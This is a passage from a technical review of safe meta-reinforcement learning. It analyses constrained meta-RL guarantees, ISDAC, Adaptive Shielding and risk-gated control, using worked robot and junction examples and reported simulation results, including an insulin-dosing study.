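Cho and Sun (2024), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, give a safety guarantee for the individual task, but only for the adapted policy. They use CPO, the trust-region method described at the start, in both loops. Each inner-loop update adapts the policy to one task by solving a small constrained optimisation problem. The outer loop then adjusts the starting policy so that its adapted versions do better. It does this using differentiable convex programming, which calculates how the solution of such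 a problem changes with its inputs.

To adapt, the agent estimates reward and cost in the test task by running the starting policy there. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, point out that this starting policy satisfies the constraint only in expectation over tasks, and that Cho and Sun do not address safe exploration during testing. If nine floors in ten are dry, the robot may begin with a policy that is too fast for the wet ones and find this out by colliding in its first episodes. Even the adapted policy is subject to the error that CPO allows, which can be large in theory.

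*Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement* (2024) adds constraints to model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for initial parameters that a few gradient steps can adapt to any training task. The outer loop uses a global safety critic, a network that predicts future cost. The inner loop can use any of several safe learning methods, so the agent's safety while it adapts depends largely on which one the designer chooses.

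Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, extend the promise to every policy that the agent runs in the test task. They do so by requiring the starting policy to be safe in each task of the family instead of on average. Their training problem is

$$\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_z\big[J_z(\mathcal{A}(\pi_\phi, z))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C,z}(\pi_\phi) \le d_z + \Delta \ \text{ for every task } z,$$

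where $\pi_\phi$ is the starting policy with parameters $\phi$, $\mathcal{A}(\pi_\phi, z)$ is the policy after one adaptation step in task $z$, $d_z$ is that task's cost limit and $\Delta$ is an allowance that the designer chooses. With an allowance of zero, the starting policy is a common safe policy. Each adaptation step then leads from a safe policy to another safe policy that earns at least as much reward.

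This strictness weakens the theorem's guarantee about reward. With no allowance for exceeding the limit, the theorem compares the adapted policy only with the best policy whose cost stays below the limit by a reserve. This reserve depends on the task distribution and grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for $\gamma = 0.99$. If the designer sets the allowance equal to the reserve, the theorem compares the adapted policy with the true optimum, but the adapted policy may then exceed the limit by that amount.

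Xu and Zhu tested the method on simulated running robots and on navigation tasks with obstacles. They tracked the highest cost in any test task, which is a better check than the average because one unsafe task can raise it. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* reports that the method strictly met the constraint, trained up to 70% faster than existing methods and tested up to 50% faster. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) has a similar aim for tasks that arrive one after another. It treats the choice of each new starting point as a decision problem in which the tasks are the states and the meta-parameters are the actions.

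### What the update needs from the test task

According to Ni and Kamgarpour, the guarantee of safety at every step assumes that the test task is known. Xu and Zhu's own formula shows more exactly what the agent needs. With a single constraint, one adaptation step produces the policy

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(f(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{\eta}\big(A_z(s,a) - u\,A_{C,z}(s,a)\big)\Big).$$

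Here $f(s,a)$ is the current policy's score for action $a$. The reward advantage $A_z(s,a)$ is the extra reward the agent can expect if it takes $a$ now and then follows the current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. The cost advantage $A_{C,z}(s,a)$ is the same quantity for cost. The multiplier $u$ is the weight given to cost relative to reward, and a larger $\eta$ makes the step smaller.

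Suppose the robot can approach a corner fast or slowly, and its starting policy does each half the time. The reward advantage is +1 for fast and −1 for slow on any floor. On a dry floor, both cost advantages are 0. On a wet floor, they are +1 for fast and −1 for slow, and cost has a weight of 2. With $\eta = 2$ in both cases, the robot's probability of approaching fast rises to 73% on the dry floor and falls to 27% on the wet one. If it used the dry-floor advantages on a wet floor, it would approach fast more often when it should do so less often.

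The update therefore requires the exact reward and cost advantages of the current policy in the test task, along with that task's cost limit, but not the transition function or a task label. An agent can calculate the advantages if it has an accurate model of the test task. Otherwise, it has to estimate them from episodes it runs there. Those episodes satisfy the constraint because the current policy is safe, but a policy computed from poor estimates may not. Xu and Zhu's safety bound has no term for this error, so if the advantages are only rough estimates, the proof covers only the starting policy. "Known" is thus a stronger condition than the update needs, but close to what the proof assumes.

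### Preparing for a hidden task in the simulator

Ni and Kamgarpour do not require these exact values. Their agent can only run a policy in the test task and record the rewards and costs. It compensates by doing much of its work in advance, in a simulator where violations do no harm.

They write the constraint so that higher values are safer:

$$V_c^z(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_z(s_t,a_t)\Big] \ge 0, \qquad -1 \le c_z \le 1.$$

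$V_c^z(\pi)$ is the policy's safety margin in task $z$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it lies between −10 and 10.

The algorithm first samples many tasks and reduces them to a small set of representatives. The distance between two tasks is the largest difference between them in any reward, any constraint value, the starting distribution or the transition probabilities after any action. The algorithm repeatedly picks as a representative the task with the most unrepresented tasks within a distance $\varepsilon$, and stops when nearly all the sampled tasks are within $\varepsilon$ of a representative. The covering number $\mathcal{C}_\varepsilon$ is the smallest number of tasks needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of all but a fraction $\delta$ of the task distribution.

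The representatives have to be close together because small differences add up over an episode. If two tasks are $\varepsilon$ apart, the same policy can differ between them by up to $L\varepsilon$ in total reward or margin, where

$$L = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L$ is 190. The theorem requires $\varepsilon \le \xi/(8L+18)$, where $\xi$ is the margin that some policy can keep in every task. For $\xi = 1$, $\varepsilon$ can be at most about 0.00065. Suppose the tasks differ only in the probability that a wheel slips, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. At that limit, each representative covers an interval about 0.0013 wide, so covering the whole range takes 385 representatives. With two kinds of floor surface whose slip probabilities vary independently, it takes 385², or about 148,000.

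For each representative task, the algorithm computes a nearly optimal policy and stores it with its expected reward and margin. It then looks for one policy $\pi_s$ that keeps a margin of at least $\xi$ in every representative task. One method, which Ni and Kamgarpour take from Xu and Zhu, improves the policy at each iteration in the task where it currently does worst. The algorithm also records the reward and margin of $\pi_s$ in each representative task. The margin differs by at most $L\varepsilon$ between a representative and a nearby task, so $\pi_s$ is also safe in every task close to a representative.

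A task far from all the representatives has no such protection, even though the assumption covers every task in the family. The guarantee therefore holds with probability at least $1 - 26\delta - 9\delta \ln \mathcal{C}_\varepsilon$, which accounts for the chance of drawing an unusual task. With $\mathcal{C}_\varepsilon = 385$ representatives and $\delta = 0.001$, this is about 92%. Even this requires a very large simulation, because the algorithm starts by sampling $(\ln\delta)^2/\delta^2$ tasks, or about 48 million.

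### How the agent tests a candidate

In the test task, the agent does not calculate a belief. It goes through the stored policies, beginning with the one that has the highest predicted reward, and eliminates those whose results don't fit. To stay safe while it does so, it runs a mixture of the candidate $\pi_l$ and the common safe policy:

$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_s + \alpha\,\pi_l.$$

Under the mixture, the agent randomly picks one policy at the start of each episode and follows it until the episode ends. It picks the candidate with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi_s$ otherwise.

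At first $\alpha$ is zero, so the agent runs only the common safe policy $\pi_s$. The agent knows how $\pi_s$ would perform in the candidate's task, so it may be able to rule out the candidate by comparing that with the performance it observes. Suppose slow driving earns less on a wet floor because the robot slips and takes longer for each delivery. A robot that observes these lower earnings can eliminate the dry-floor policies without running any of them. If $\pi_s$ performs equally well in every task, the agent learns nothing from it and has to try the candidates.

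After $n$ episodes with the same mixture, the agent eliminates the candidate if the average reward or the average margin differs from the prediction by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4K/\delta)}{n(1-\gamma)^2}} + \varepsilon(L+1),$$

where $K$ is the total number of episodes. The first term allows for chance and the second for errors from training. The test uses only episode totals, so it ignores evidence in the individual transitions that Bayes' rule would use. In return, the agent does not need the probability of each observation in each task.

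A candidate that survives for long enough gets a larger share of the episodes. The first increase follows from a worst-case calculation, given here without the small error terms. By this point, the agent has enough data to conclude that the margin of $\pi_s$ is at least half its stored value $v_s$. It has no data on the candidate, whose margin could be as low as $-1/(1-\gamma)$. The mixture is sure to satisfy the constraint if

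$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{v_s}{2} - \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma} \ge 0,$$

and the largest weight for which this is true is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{v_s}{v_s + 2/(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $v_s = 1$, this is $1/(1+20) = 1/21$, or about 5%. If the error terms are as large as the theorem permits, it drops to 3.6%.

Each later test that the candidate passes multiplies the odds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ by 1.5, again ignoring the error terms. A pass shows that the mixture still has at least half its predicted margin, and the increase is too small to use up that remaining margin. The table gives some of the steps for $\gamma = 0.9$, $v_s = 1$, $\delta = 0.001$ and $K$ = 10 million, if the candidate's own predicted margin is zero.

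| Increases so far | Share of episodes that run the candidate | Episodes before the next increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78,000 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 86,000 |
| 5 | 20% | 123,000 |
| 9 | 56% | 407,000 |

The tests become longer because the candidate, as is often true of optimal policies, uses up its whole cost limit and leaves no margin. The mixture's margin therefore shrinks as the candidate's share grows, and the agent needs more data to confirm that half of that margin is left. With these numbers, the agent needs about 1.2 million episodes before it runs even a correct candidate more than half the time. The formulas allow for the worst case throughout, so a designer willing to give up the proof could have the agent adopt the candidate sooner.

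### What the constraint permits in a single episode

Ni and Kamgarpour call exploration safe if every policy the agent runs satisfies the constraint. The policy here is the mixture, and its margin is an average over episodes. When the candidate has a weight of 1/21, the agent runs it for the whole episode in about one episode out of 21, and nothing stops it if it turns out to be dangerous.

The calculation works because the policy is drawn once per episode, which makes the mixture's reward and margin weighted averages of those of its two parts. This would not hold if a policy were drawn anew at every step. For example, if one policy passes a pillar on the left and the other on the right, a robot that keeps switching between them may hit it.

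Consider a candidate that is as bad as possible in the test task. It drives the robot into the shelves at once and leaves it there, which gives it a margin of −10. If $\pi_s$ has a margin of 1, the mixture's margin is

$$\tfrac{20}{21}\times 1 - \tfrac{1}{21}\times 10 = \tfrac{10}{21} \approx 0.48,$$

so the mixture satisfies the constraint. The predicted margin was 20/21, or about 0.95, because the candidate's own prediction was zero. The agent eliminates the candidate once the permitted deviation falls below the gap of 0.48. With the settings from the table, this takes about 21,500 episodes if the rewards give no earlier clue, and the robot runs the candidate in about 1,000 of them. All 21,500 episodes still count as safe exploration.

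A streaming service could accept this, but a robot that a single crash would destroy could not, and a state-wise constraint would forbid it.

### How many episodes the agent needs

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that the number of samples from the test task needed for a feasible policy within about $\varepsilon$ of the optimal reward is at most of the order

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{C}_{\xi\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3}(\mathcal{D},\delta)}{\xi^{2}\,\varepsilon^{2}\,(1-\gamma)^{5}}\right),$$

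where $\mathcal{D}$ is the task distribution and the tilde means that the expression leaves out logarithmic factors. Twice as many representative tasks require twice as many samples.

The safety margin $\xi$ affects the bound in two ways. Halving it makes the bound four times as large through the denominator, and also halves the radius within which a representative counts as close. If the tasks vary continuously in one quantity, such as the slip probability, the smaller radius roughly doubles the number of representatives, so the bound becomes about eight times as large. With a short list of clearly different tasks, the number of representatives can't exceed the length of the list, so the bound becomes only about four times as large. A common safe policy that only just satisfies the constraint has a small margin, so it is of little use as a starting point.

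The number of states and actions does not appear in the bound. Without a training phase, the best comparable bound for a method that learns a model of the environment is of the order

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{|S|^2|A|}{\xi^{2}\,\varepsilon^{2}\,(1-\gamma)^{6}}\right).$$

For a grid of 49 cells with four actions, $|S|^2|A|$ is 9,604. Training on the family helps most if the number of representatives is far smaller than this. Ni and Kamgarpour expect the number to be small when the distribution is concentrated, so that most tasks are similar. They expect little benefit when many quantities vary independently and uniformly, because the number of representatives then grows exponentially with the number of quantities.

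They also construct a family of tasks for which no algorithm can improve on their bound by more than constant and logarithmic factors. In this family, a branching corridor leads to many gates, and the tasks differ in the transition probability behind one of them, so the agent has to collect evidence about each gate. This lower bound holds even for an agent that can try any action in any state without travelling there first. It also holds for agents that violate the constraint while they learn, as long as their final policy satisfies it. In the hardest cases, therefore, keeping every mixture within the constraint adds little to the number of samples already needed to find a final policy that satisfies it exactly. Families whose tasks are easy to tell apart may need far fewer samples.

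A designer who accepts small violations can get a better bound on lost reward. Ni and Kamgarpour analyse a version of the algorithm that runs each candidate directly, without mixing. The leading term of its total lost reward over $K$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}_\varepsilon K}/(1-\gamma)$, compared with $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}_\varepsilon K}/\big((1-\gamma)^2\xi\big)$ with mixing. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\xi = 1$, mixing makes this term ten times as large. Without mixing, the total constraint violation may also grow with the square root of $K$. These are upper bounds, so the actual difference in lost reward may be smaller or larger.

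### The gridworld experiment

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm on a simulated seven-by-seven grid. The agent moves up, down, left or right towards a goal, where it stays and earns a reward of 10 per step. Some cells in the third and fifth columns are unsafe, and entering one incurs a cost of 10. The discounted total cost may not exceed 1.5 on average, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$.

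The hidden quantity is the noise level, which determines how often a random move replaces the intended one. It comes from a normal distribution centred at 0.3 and cut off at 0 and 0.5. When noise is low, the best policy takes a short route through the fourth column, between the unsafe cells. When noise is higher, the agent is too likely to stray into one of those cells, so the best policy takes a longer route around the edge of the grid.

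The researchers compared their algorithm with Xu and Zhu's method, DOPE+, and LB-SGD on ten test tasks. DOPE+ and LB-SGD have no training phase of their own, but all four algorithms started from the same safe policy. All four stayed within the cost limit throughout. The new algorithm lost about half as much reward during adaptation as the best of the others, which supports the claim that stored policies speed up learning.

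The experiment is weaker evidence about safety. None of the algorithms violated the constraint, so it could not show that one was safer than another. The common safe policy was also unusually easy to find. A policy that satisfies the constraint at the highest noise level, 0.5, satisfies it at every lower one, so the researchers only had to compute the optimal policy for that level. Few families of tasks have one member that is the most dangerous for every policy. The constraint was also fairly loose. Entering an unsafe cell for one step after five steps adds $10 \times 0.9^5$, or about 5.9, to the discounted total for that episode, so a policy could do this in a quarter of its episodes and still meet the limit of 1.5 on the average.

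### When a common safe policy exists

The whole construction depends on the assumption that some policy $\pi$ and some $\xi > 0$ satisfy

$$V_c^z(\pi) \ge \xi \quad \text{for every task } z \text{ in the family.}$$

Ni and Kamgarpour call this the simultaneous Slater's condition and note that Xu and Zhu also use it. They give the example of autonomous driving, where the condition holds if a single policy avoids all collisions in every task. This condition is much stronger than assuming that each task has its own safe policy.

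The junction from earlier shows the difference. Suppose first that the robot must take one of the two roads immediately. However it chooses, its chance of falling is at least 50% in at least one of the two tasks. The assumption therefore fails for any limit below 50%, even though each task has a perfectly safe road.

Now suppose the robot can also wait at the junction without risk. Waiting is safe in both tasks, so the assumption holds, with a margin equal to the permitted risk of falling. If the robot cannot wait but can probe as before, and its state includes the probe results so far, a common safe policy exists for any limit on that risk above the 0.106 calculated earlier.

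The margin must be greater than zero, which excludes the strictest form of safety. If the constraint counts only falls and the limit is zero, waiting satisfies it exactly but leaves no margin. The first mixing weight is then zero, and the agent never tries a candidate. With a limit of 5%, it can use the permitted risk to learn. Waiting looks the same in both tasks, so the agent has to take a road in a small share of its episodes to find out which one is safe. This again assumes that someone replaces a robot that falls.

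Designers can sometimes make the assumption true. The constraint applies to episodes that begin in the family's starting states, so a warehouse owner can make slow driving safe on every floor by always starting the robot at rest and away from the shelves. Adding an option to stop helps in a warehouse but may not on a motorway, where a stationary car is a hazard.

When the assumption holds, an agent that doesn't know the task earns less reward and takes longer, but it is not forced to violate the constraint. The warehouse robot, for example, drives slowly until it knows the floor.

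## Simulation experiments with agents that infer the task and filter their actions

The guarantees for families of tasks assume an agent can repeat the same task over many episodes. An agent with only one run must infer its task and avoid danger at the same time. Researchers have tried several ways to do this in simulation. Two combine a learned summary of the agent's observations with a filter that replaces risky actions, and a third estimates the risk of each action directly from recent observations.

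### How ISDAC works

Li and colleagues turned their equations for the safety value into an algorithm called Information Safety Dual Actor-Critic (ISDAC). ISDAC replaces the exact belief with the output of an encoder, a neural network that takes the history of states, actions, rewards and constraint values as input. The encoder outputs a normal distribution, from which the agent draws a vector $\xi$ that represents the task. As the history grows, the distribution should narrow around a vector characteristic of the true task.

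The encoder follows the design of PEARL, a widely used meta-reinforcement learning algorithm from 2019 that has no safety mechanism. PEARL infers a task representation from experience and gives it to the policy as an input, so the agent can adapt without retraining.

ISDAC trains two pairs of networks, each with an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their long-term value. The first pair maximises reward. In the second, the safety critic $Q_h(s,a,\xi)$ estimates the discounted probability of never violating the constraint, and the safety actor chooses the action with the highest estimate.

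At each step, the agent draws a new $\xi$, and the reward actor proposes an action. If the safety critic's estimate for that action is below $1-\delta$, the agent takes the safety actor's action instead. ISDAC doesn't check this replacement against the threshold, so the agent may still take an action that the critic rates as unsafe when no safer one is available.

The discount limits how far ahead the filter looks. With a safety discount factor of 0.99 and $\delta = 0.05$, the filter blocks an action that makes a violation certain within 298 steps, but allows one that makes a violation certain only after that.

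During training in a simulator, the reward actor also receives a Lagrangian penalty when the critic's score for its actions falls below the threshold, so it learns to propose fewer actions that the filter would block. The encoder learns from the errors of both critics. At test time the networks stay fixed, and the agent adapts only through its growing history.

### Two tests with a simulated runner

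Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that runs along a line. The first environment has two tasks, running forwards and running backwards. The reward at each step is the speed in the desired direction minus a small penalty for effort. The speed may not exceed 6.0 in either direction, but the robot can always get more reward by breaking this limit.

In the second environment, each task has a target speed between 0 and 3, and the robot loses reward in proportion to the difference between its speed and the target. There are 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks. The speed limit is 1.5, so the robot can reach targets up to 1.5 without violating the constraint, but it has to give up reward on higher ones. Over targets spread evenly from 0 to 3, a robot that obeys the limit misses its target by at least 0.375 on average.

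The comparison included PEARL and PEARL-Lagrangian, which adds a learned estimate of total cost and a Lagrangian penalty to PEARL. Each algorithm ran with three random seeds. PEARL earned high rewards but often broke the speed limit. PEARL-Lagrangian broke it less often, but its violations stayed well above zero. ISDAC had almost no violations in either environment and earned competitive rewards. With low target speeds it performed about as well as PEARL, and with high ones it earned less because it stayed within the limit.

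These results show that ISDAC can enforce a state-wise constraint while it infers the task, but not which part of the algorithm is responsible. All three algorithms infer a task representation, but only ISDAC has a state-wise safety critic and a filter that operates at test time. The experiments do not include a version of ISDAC without the filter, or one whose safety critic ignores $\xi$.

The comparison also leaves out the earlier safe meta-learning methods by Khattar and colleagues, Cho and Sun, and Xu and Zhu. Li and colleagues report that they could not get these methods to perform satisfactorily with the amount of simulated experience allowed, perhaps because the methods need more data. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that ISDAC is safer than any of these methods when they are well trained.

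### Why these tests leave the main claim untested

The paper's central theoretical claim is that the same physical state can have different safety values under different beliefs. This cannot happen in either HalfCheetah environment, because the robot's dynamics and speed limit are the same in every task and only the reward differs.

Two runners moving at a speed of 1.4 have the same safest action, even if one believes its target is 0.5 and the other believes it is 2.5. A safety critic with no information about the task could in principle be as accurate as one that has it. The reward actor does need to infer the target, so the experiments test inference about reward.

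Hiding a speed limit would not make the test much better. The agent observes its constraint value at every step, and if that value is the limit minus the current speed, the agent can work out the limit from its first observation. A proper test would hide something that takes time to discover and changes which actions are safe, such as friction or the strength of the robot's motors.

### A safety critic that does not expect to learn

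In such a test, ISDAC might have a problem that the HalfCheetah experiments could not reveal. The following argument is an interpretation of the published training rule, not a finding of Li and colleagues.

The rule trains the safety critic to match the target

$$\hat Q_h = (1-\gamma_h)\,g + \gamma_h\,g\,Q_h\big(s',\,\pi_h(s',\xi),\,\xi\big),$$

where $g$ is 1 in a safe state and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state and $\pi_h$ is the safety actor. The same sample $\xi$ appears in the current estimate and in the value of the next state. In the exact equation, the next value depends on a new belief $b'$, which includes what the agent has just observed. The critic's target contains no such update.

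The effect depends on what $\xi$ represents. During training, the encoder usually receives a batch of stored transitions from the task, which is often enough to identify it. The critic then learns how safe an action is for an agent that knows its task. At test time, to the extent that a sample identifies a task, the filter evaluates actions as if the agent knew that task was the true one, even if the encoder is still very uncertain.

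At the junction with one safe road and one fatal drop, an uncertain encoder would produce "left safe" and "right safe" about equally often. Suppose it produces "left safe". The reward actor and the critic both receive this sample, so the actor proposes the left road and the critic gives it a safety value of 1. A filter with a 95% threshold approves the choice, although the true value is 0.5. The safety actor would also choose left, because probing scores only 0.98. Probing scores lower because the loose ground may give way, and a better view adds nothing for an agent that takes the sample as the true task.

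The sample might also carry no information about the task, for instance if the encoder gives every short history the same $\xi$. The critic then learns from a mixture of both tasks and evaluates actions as if the agent will never learn which task it faces. It gives probing a score of $0.98 \times 0.5 = 0.49$, slightly less than guessing. Every action scores below the threshold, and the safety actor picks a road.

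The table compares these cases with the exact safety value, ignoring the small effect of the discount.

| How the critic evaluates actions | Left road | Right road | Probe | Survival if the robot takes the highest-scoring action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact safety value at an even belief | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| One sample, "left safe" | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Sample with no information about the task | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
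| Average over many samples | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.894 |

The last row suggests an easy improvement, which is to average the critic's estimates over many samples before each action. The agent would then probe until one answer led by three, which is the best rule at this junction. The average still overestimates safety because it amounts to QMDP, and averaging would fail if the robot could also wait at a risk of 1% per step.

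The critic's failure to anticipate new evidence matters less when that evidence arrives without risk before the agent has to commit. ISDAC draws a new $\xi$ at each step, so the agent uses evidence once it has arrived. A robot that could see the safe road clearly while approaching the junction would reach it with the right sample.

In *PIGDreamer*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the MDP bound, which averages the values of known states over the belief, to agents whose critics see the full state during training. They present the higher values as an advantage and conclude that methods without the extra information tend to underestimate risk. But their value equation maximises, and the inequality reverses for an agent that minimises cost. At the junction, a robot that knows the task can reduce the probability of destruction to 0 in each task, so the average is 0, but the true minimum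 under an even belief is 0.106.

This error arises when both the critic and the actor it evaluates receive the true task. If only the critic receives it, the critic can correctly estimate how often an uninformed actor fails in each task. PIGDreamer trains its agent this way, giving the hidden information to the critics but not to the actor.

### A shield that estimates the dynamics

Adaptive Shielding, the method of Kwon and colleagues, addresses tasks in which hidden quantities such as friction and gravity really do change the dynamics. The method estimates the current dynamics with a function encoder, which predicts the next state as a weighted sum of learned functions:

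$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

The basis functions $g_i$ are neural networks trained in advance on many versions of the environment. During a run, the networks stay fixed, and the agent uses least squares to fit the coefficients $b_i$ to the transitions it has seen so far. This requires inverting only a small $k \times k$ matrix. The policy also receives the coefficients as an input.

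For the warehouse robot, one basis function might be enough. Braking for a tenth of a second reduces its speed by about 0.59 metres per second on the dry floor and 0.10 on the wet one. A function that equals −0.98 when the robot brakes and 0 when it rolls can describe both changes, with the friction coefficient as its weight. The robot can infer the weight from one braking step, but not from steady rolling, because any weight multiplied by zero fits equally well.

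These coefficients are a single best estimate, not a probability for each possible task. The method handles uncertainty separately through conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns past prediction errors into a safety margin. The next error should exceed this margin at most 2% of the time, so the agent sorts its past $t$ errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position $\lceil 0.98\,(t+1) \rceil$. With 100 errors, this is the second largest. With fewer than 49, the position is beyond the end of the list, so no finite margin guarantees the 2% limit.

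The 2% guarantee holds if past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A moving robot's errors generally aren't exchangeable, because its behaviour changes as it goes. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version that adjusts the margin as new errors come in.

The shield first checks whether the robot is close enough to a hazard for the next step to matter. If it is, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts the result of each. It scores each action by subtracting twice the conformal margin from the predicted clearance, once for the error in the robot's position and once for the error in the hazard's. If the predicted clearance is 12 centimetres, an action scores 2 and passes with a margin of 5 centimetres, but scores −2 and fails with a margin of 7. The shield picks at random among the best-scoring actions that pass,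 or takes the highest-scoring action if none does.

The shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead because prediction errors accumulate. If the warehouse robot is one metre from the shelf and the shield looks a tenth of a second ahead, it would predict that the robot will still be about 0.8 metres away. The shield could approve every action even though, on a wet floor, the crash is already unavoidable. Kwon and colleagues partly compensate by adding a term to the training objective that discourages the policy from choosing actions with a high long-term cost.

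They also prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most $\delta + \bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$ if the margin's error rate is at most $\delta$. Here $\bar\epsilon$ is the long-run share of steps at which no action passes. If $\delta$ is 2% and no action passes at 5% of steps, the bound is 6.9%.

### Violation rates under hidden friction and gravity

Kwon and colleagues tested Adaptive Shielding in Safety-Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. Two types of robot, Point and Car, had to reach a goal, press a button, push an object or drive in a circle. In each episode, gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction were between 0.3 and 1.7 times their normal values. Adaptive Shielding had to infer these values, while the six baselines, including CPO and several Lagrangian methods, received them as inputs.

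The paper describes the new method's violation rates as consistently lower, but its detailed results are mixed. The table compares RCPO, the Lagrangian method the researchers built on, with the combination of the shield and the extra training term. The ranges cover versions in which the shield samples 5, 10, 20 or 50 actions.

| Robot and task | Unsafe steps with RCPO | Unsafe steps with the shield and training term |
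|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 2.50% | 1.96–2.34% |
| Point, button | 1.69% | 1.58–2.43% |
| Point, push | 0.63% | 0.51–0.90% |
| Point, circle | 2.47% | 1.38–2.16% |
| Car, goal | 2.23% | 1.84–2.65% |
| Car, button | 1.89% | 1.52–1.99% |
| Car, push | 0.60% | 0.50–0.86% |
| Car, circle | 1.58% | 1.28–1.88% |

The new method had a lower violation rate than RCPO in 19 of the 32 comparisons, but it was better at every sample size in only two of the eight tasks. Each figure is an average over three seeds, and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between seeds. Sampling more actions did not reliably help. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to large prediction errors, which make the shield's ranking of actions unreliable. In five of the eight tasks, RCPO already had a violation rate below 2%, so a theorem whose lowest possible bound is 2% is not very informative for those tasks.

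The improvement was larger when they started from PPO-Lagrangian, another standard method. For the Point robot driving in a circle, the violation rate fell from 13.4% to between 2.0% and 4.3%. But the training term alone reduced it to 2.2%, so the shield contributed little there. For the Car robot in the same task, the training term reduced the rate from 2.6% to 1.7%, and adding the shield lowered it to between 0.9% and 1.5%.

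The tests with unseen parameters used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5 times normal, and added two hazards in most tasks. The combined method balanced reward and safety well. CPO also had few violations but earned much less reward. The function encoder predicted the next state about as accurately as models that received the true parameters, which suggests that inference was not the main source of error.

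A further test on HalfCheetah varied 14 properties of the robot and its surroundings, including friction, the lengths of its body parts and the strength of its motors. The speed limit was 2.0. This comes closer to the missing test of ISDAC, because the dynamics change. Adaptive Shielding achieved a better balance than RCPO, even though RCPO received the true parameters. Even here, a robot that runs slowly enough obeys the limit in every task.

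Another of their experiments helps separate the difficulty of a varying task from the difficulty of a hidden one. They trained existing safe methods once with fixed parameters and once with parameters that changed every episode, and told the policy the new values each time. For the Point robot, total return during training fell from 25.9 to 16.5, and total cost, which reflects safety violations, more than doubled from 18.0 to 38.4. Learning one policy for many kinds of dynamics is hard even when the task is known, so comparing a fixed environment with a hidden, varying one would exaggerate the harm from not knowing the task.

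The added computation was modest. Episodes took 5% to 45% longer than with RCPO, and the shield had to check actions at 7% to 29% of steps.

### The first hundred steps

Adaptive Shielding offers the least protection at the start of a run, the period that matters most when the task is hidden. During the first 100 steps of each episode, the agent collects prediction errors without applying a conformal margin, so the shield makes no allowance for uncertainty. Its predictions are also likely to be worst then, because its coefficients are based on few transitions.

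If each step lasted a tenth of a second, the warehouse robot, moving at 2 metres per second, would travel 20 metres before its first margin was ready. A robot that started one metre from the shelf would reach it in five steps.

The reported violation rates cover whole episodes, so an agent could have a low rate and still be dangerous at the start. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a rate of 2% means 20 unsafe steps. If all of them fell within the first 100 steps, the rate during that period would be 20%. The long-run bound doesn't account for early accidents either.

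Waiting for the margin does not always solve the problem either. Suppose the robot rolls steadily for 100 steps on a wet floor while its model still contains the dry friction coefficient. Its predictions are almost perfect, so the margin is close to zero. When it finally brakes near a shelf, its speed falls by 0.10 metres per second in the first tenth of a second instead of the predicted 0.59. The earlier errors did not reveal the wrong coefficient because the robot collected them while rolling steadily, which looks the same on wet and dry floors.

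A designer could reduce both risks by making the robot drive slowly at first and brake a few times in an open area, so that the coefficients and the margin are based partly on how it brakes.

### Estimating risk without a belief

An agent may not need to infer its task if it can predict which actions will soon cause harm. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, train a network that takes a short window of recent observations and actions and outputs, for each available action $a$, an estimate $\hat\rho(a)$ of the near-term risk of a violation.

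The agent also has several critics that estimate long-term reward. It combines the highest of their estimates, $Q^+$, with the lowest, $Q^-$:

$$Q^{\text{gate}}(a) = (1-\hat\rho(a))\,Q^+(a) + \hat\rho(a)\,Q^-(a).$$

An action with a risk of 0.2 and estimates between 4 and 10 scores 8.8. One with a risk of 0.05 and estimates between 8.5 and 9 scores 8.975, so the agent prefers it. The agent considers only actions whose risk is at most a chosen threshold, 0.25 in the main glucose experiments, and takes the least risky action if none qualifies.

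This method could handle the junction better than a filter that relies on one sampled task. If the network trained on both tasks, it would learn that each road is fatal half the time when the window contains no views. Both roads would then exceed the threshold, so the robot could only probe. After one view, the risk of the indicated road falls to 0.2. A threshold of 0.25 would let the robot take that road, giving it an overall survival chance of 0.784. With a threshold of 0.05, it would have to keep probing until one answer led by three, as the best rule requires. This assumes that the window is long enough to hold all the views.

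Liu and colleagues tested the method on 10 simulated adults and 10 simulated adolescents with type 1 diabetes. The controller chose an insulin dose every three minutes, using a 24-minute window. It trained on each patient for a month and was then tested for two weeks. The target range for blood glucose was 70 to 180 mg/dL, and values below this range are more immediately dangerous than values above it.

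| Controller | Adults: in range | Adults: below 70 | Adolescents: in range | Adolescents: below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk gating | 82.0% | 4.2% | 71.6% | 11.2% |
| Conventional feedback controller (PID) | 80.4% | 9.7% | 66.6% | 20.3% |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0% | 1.9% | 66.3% | 13.3% |
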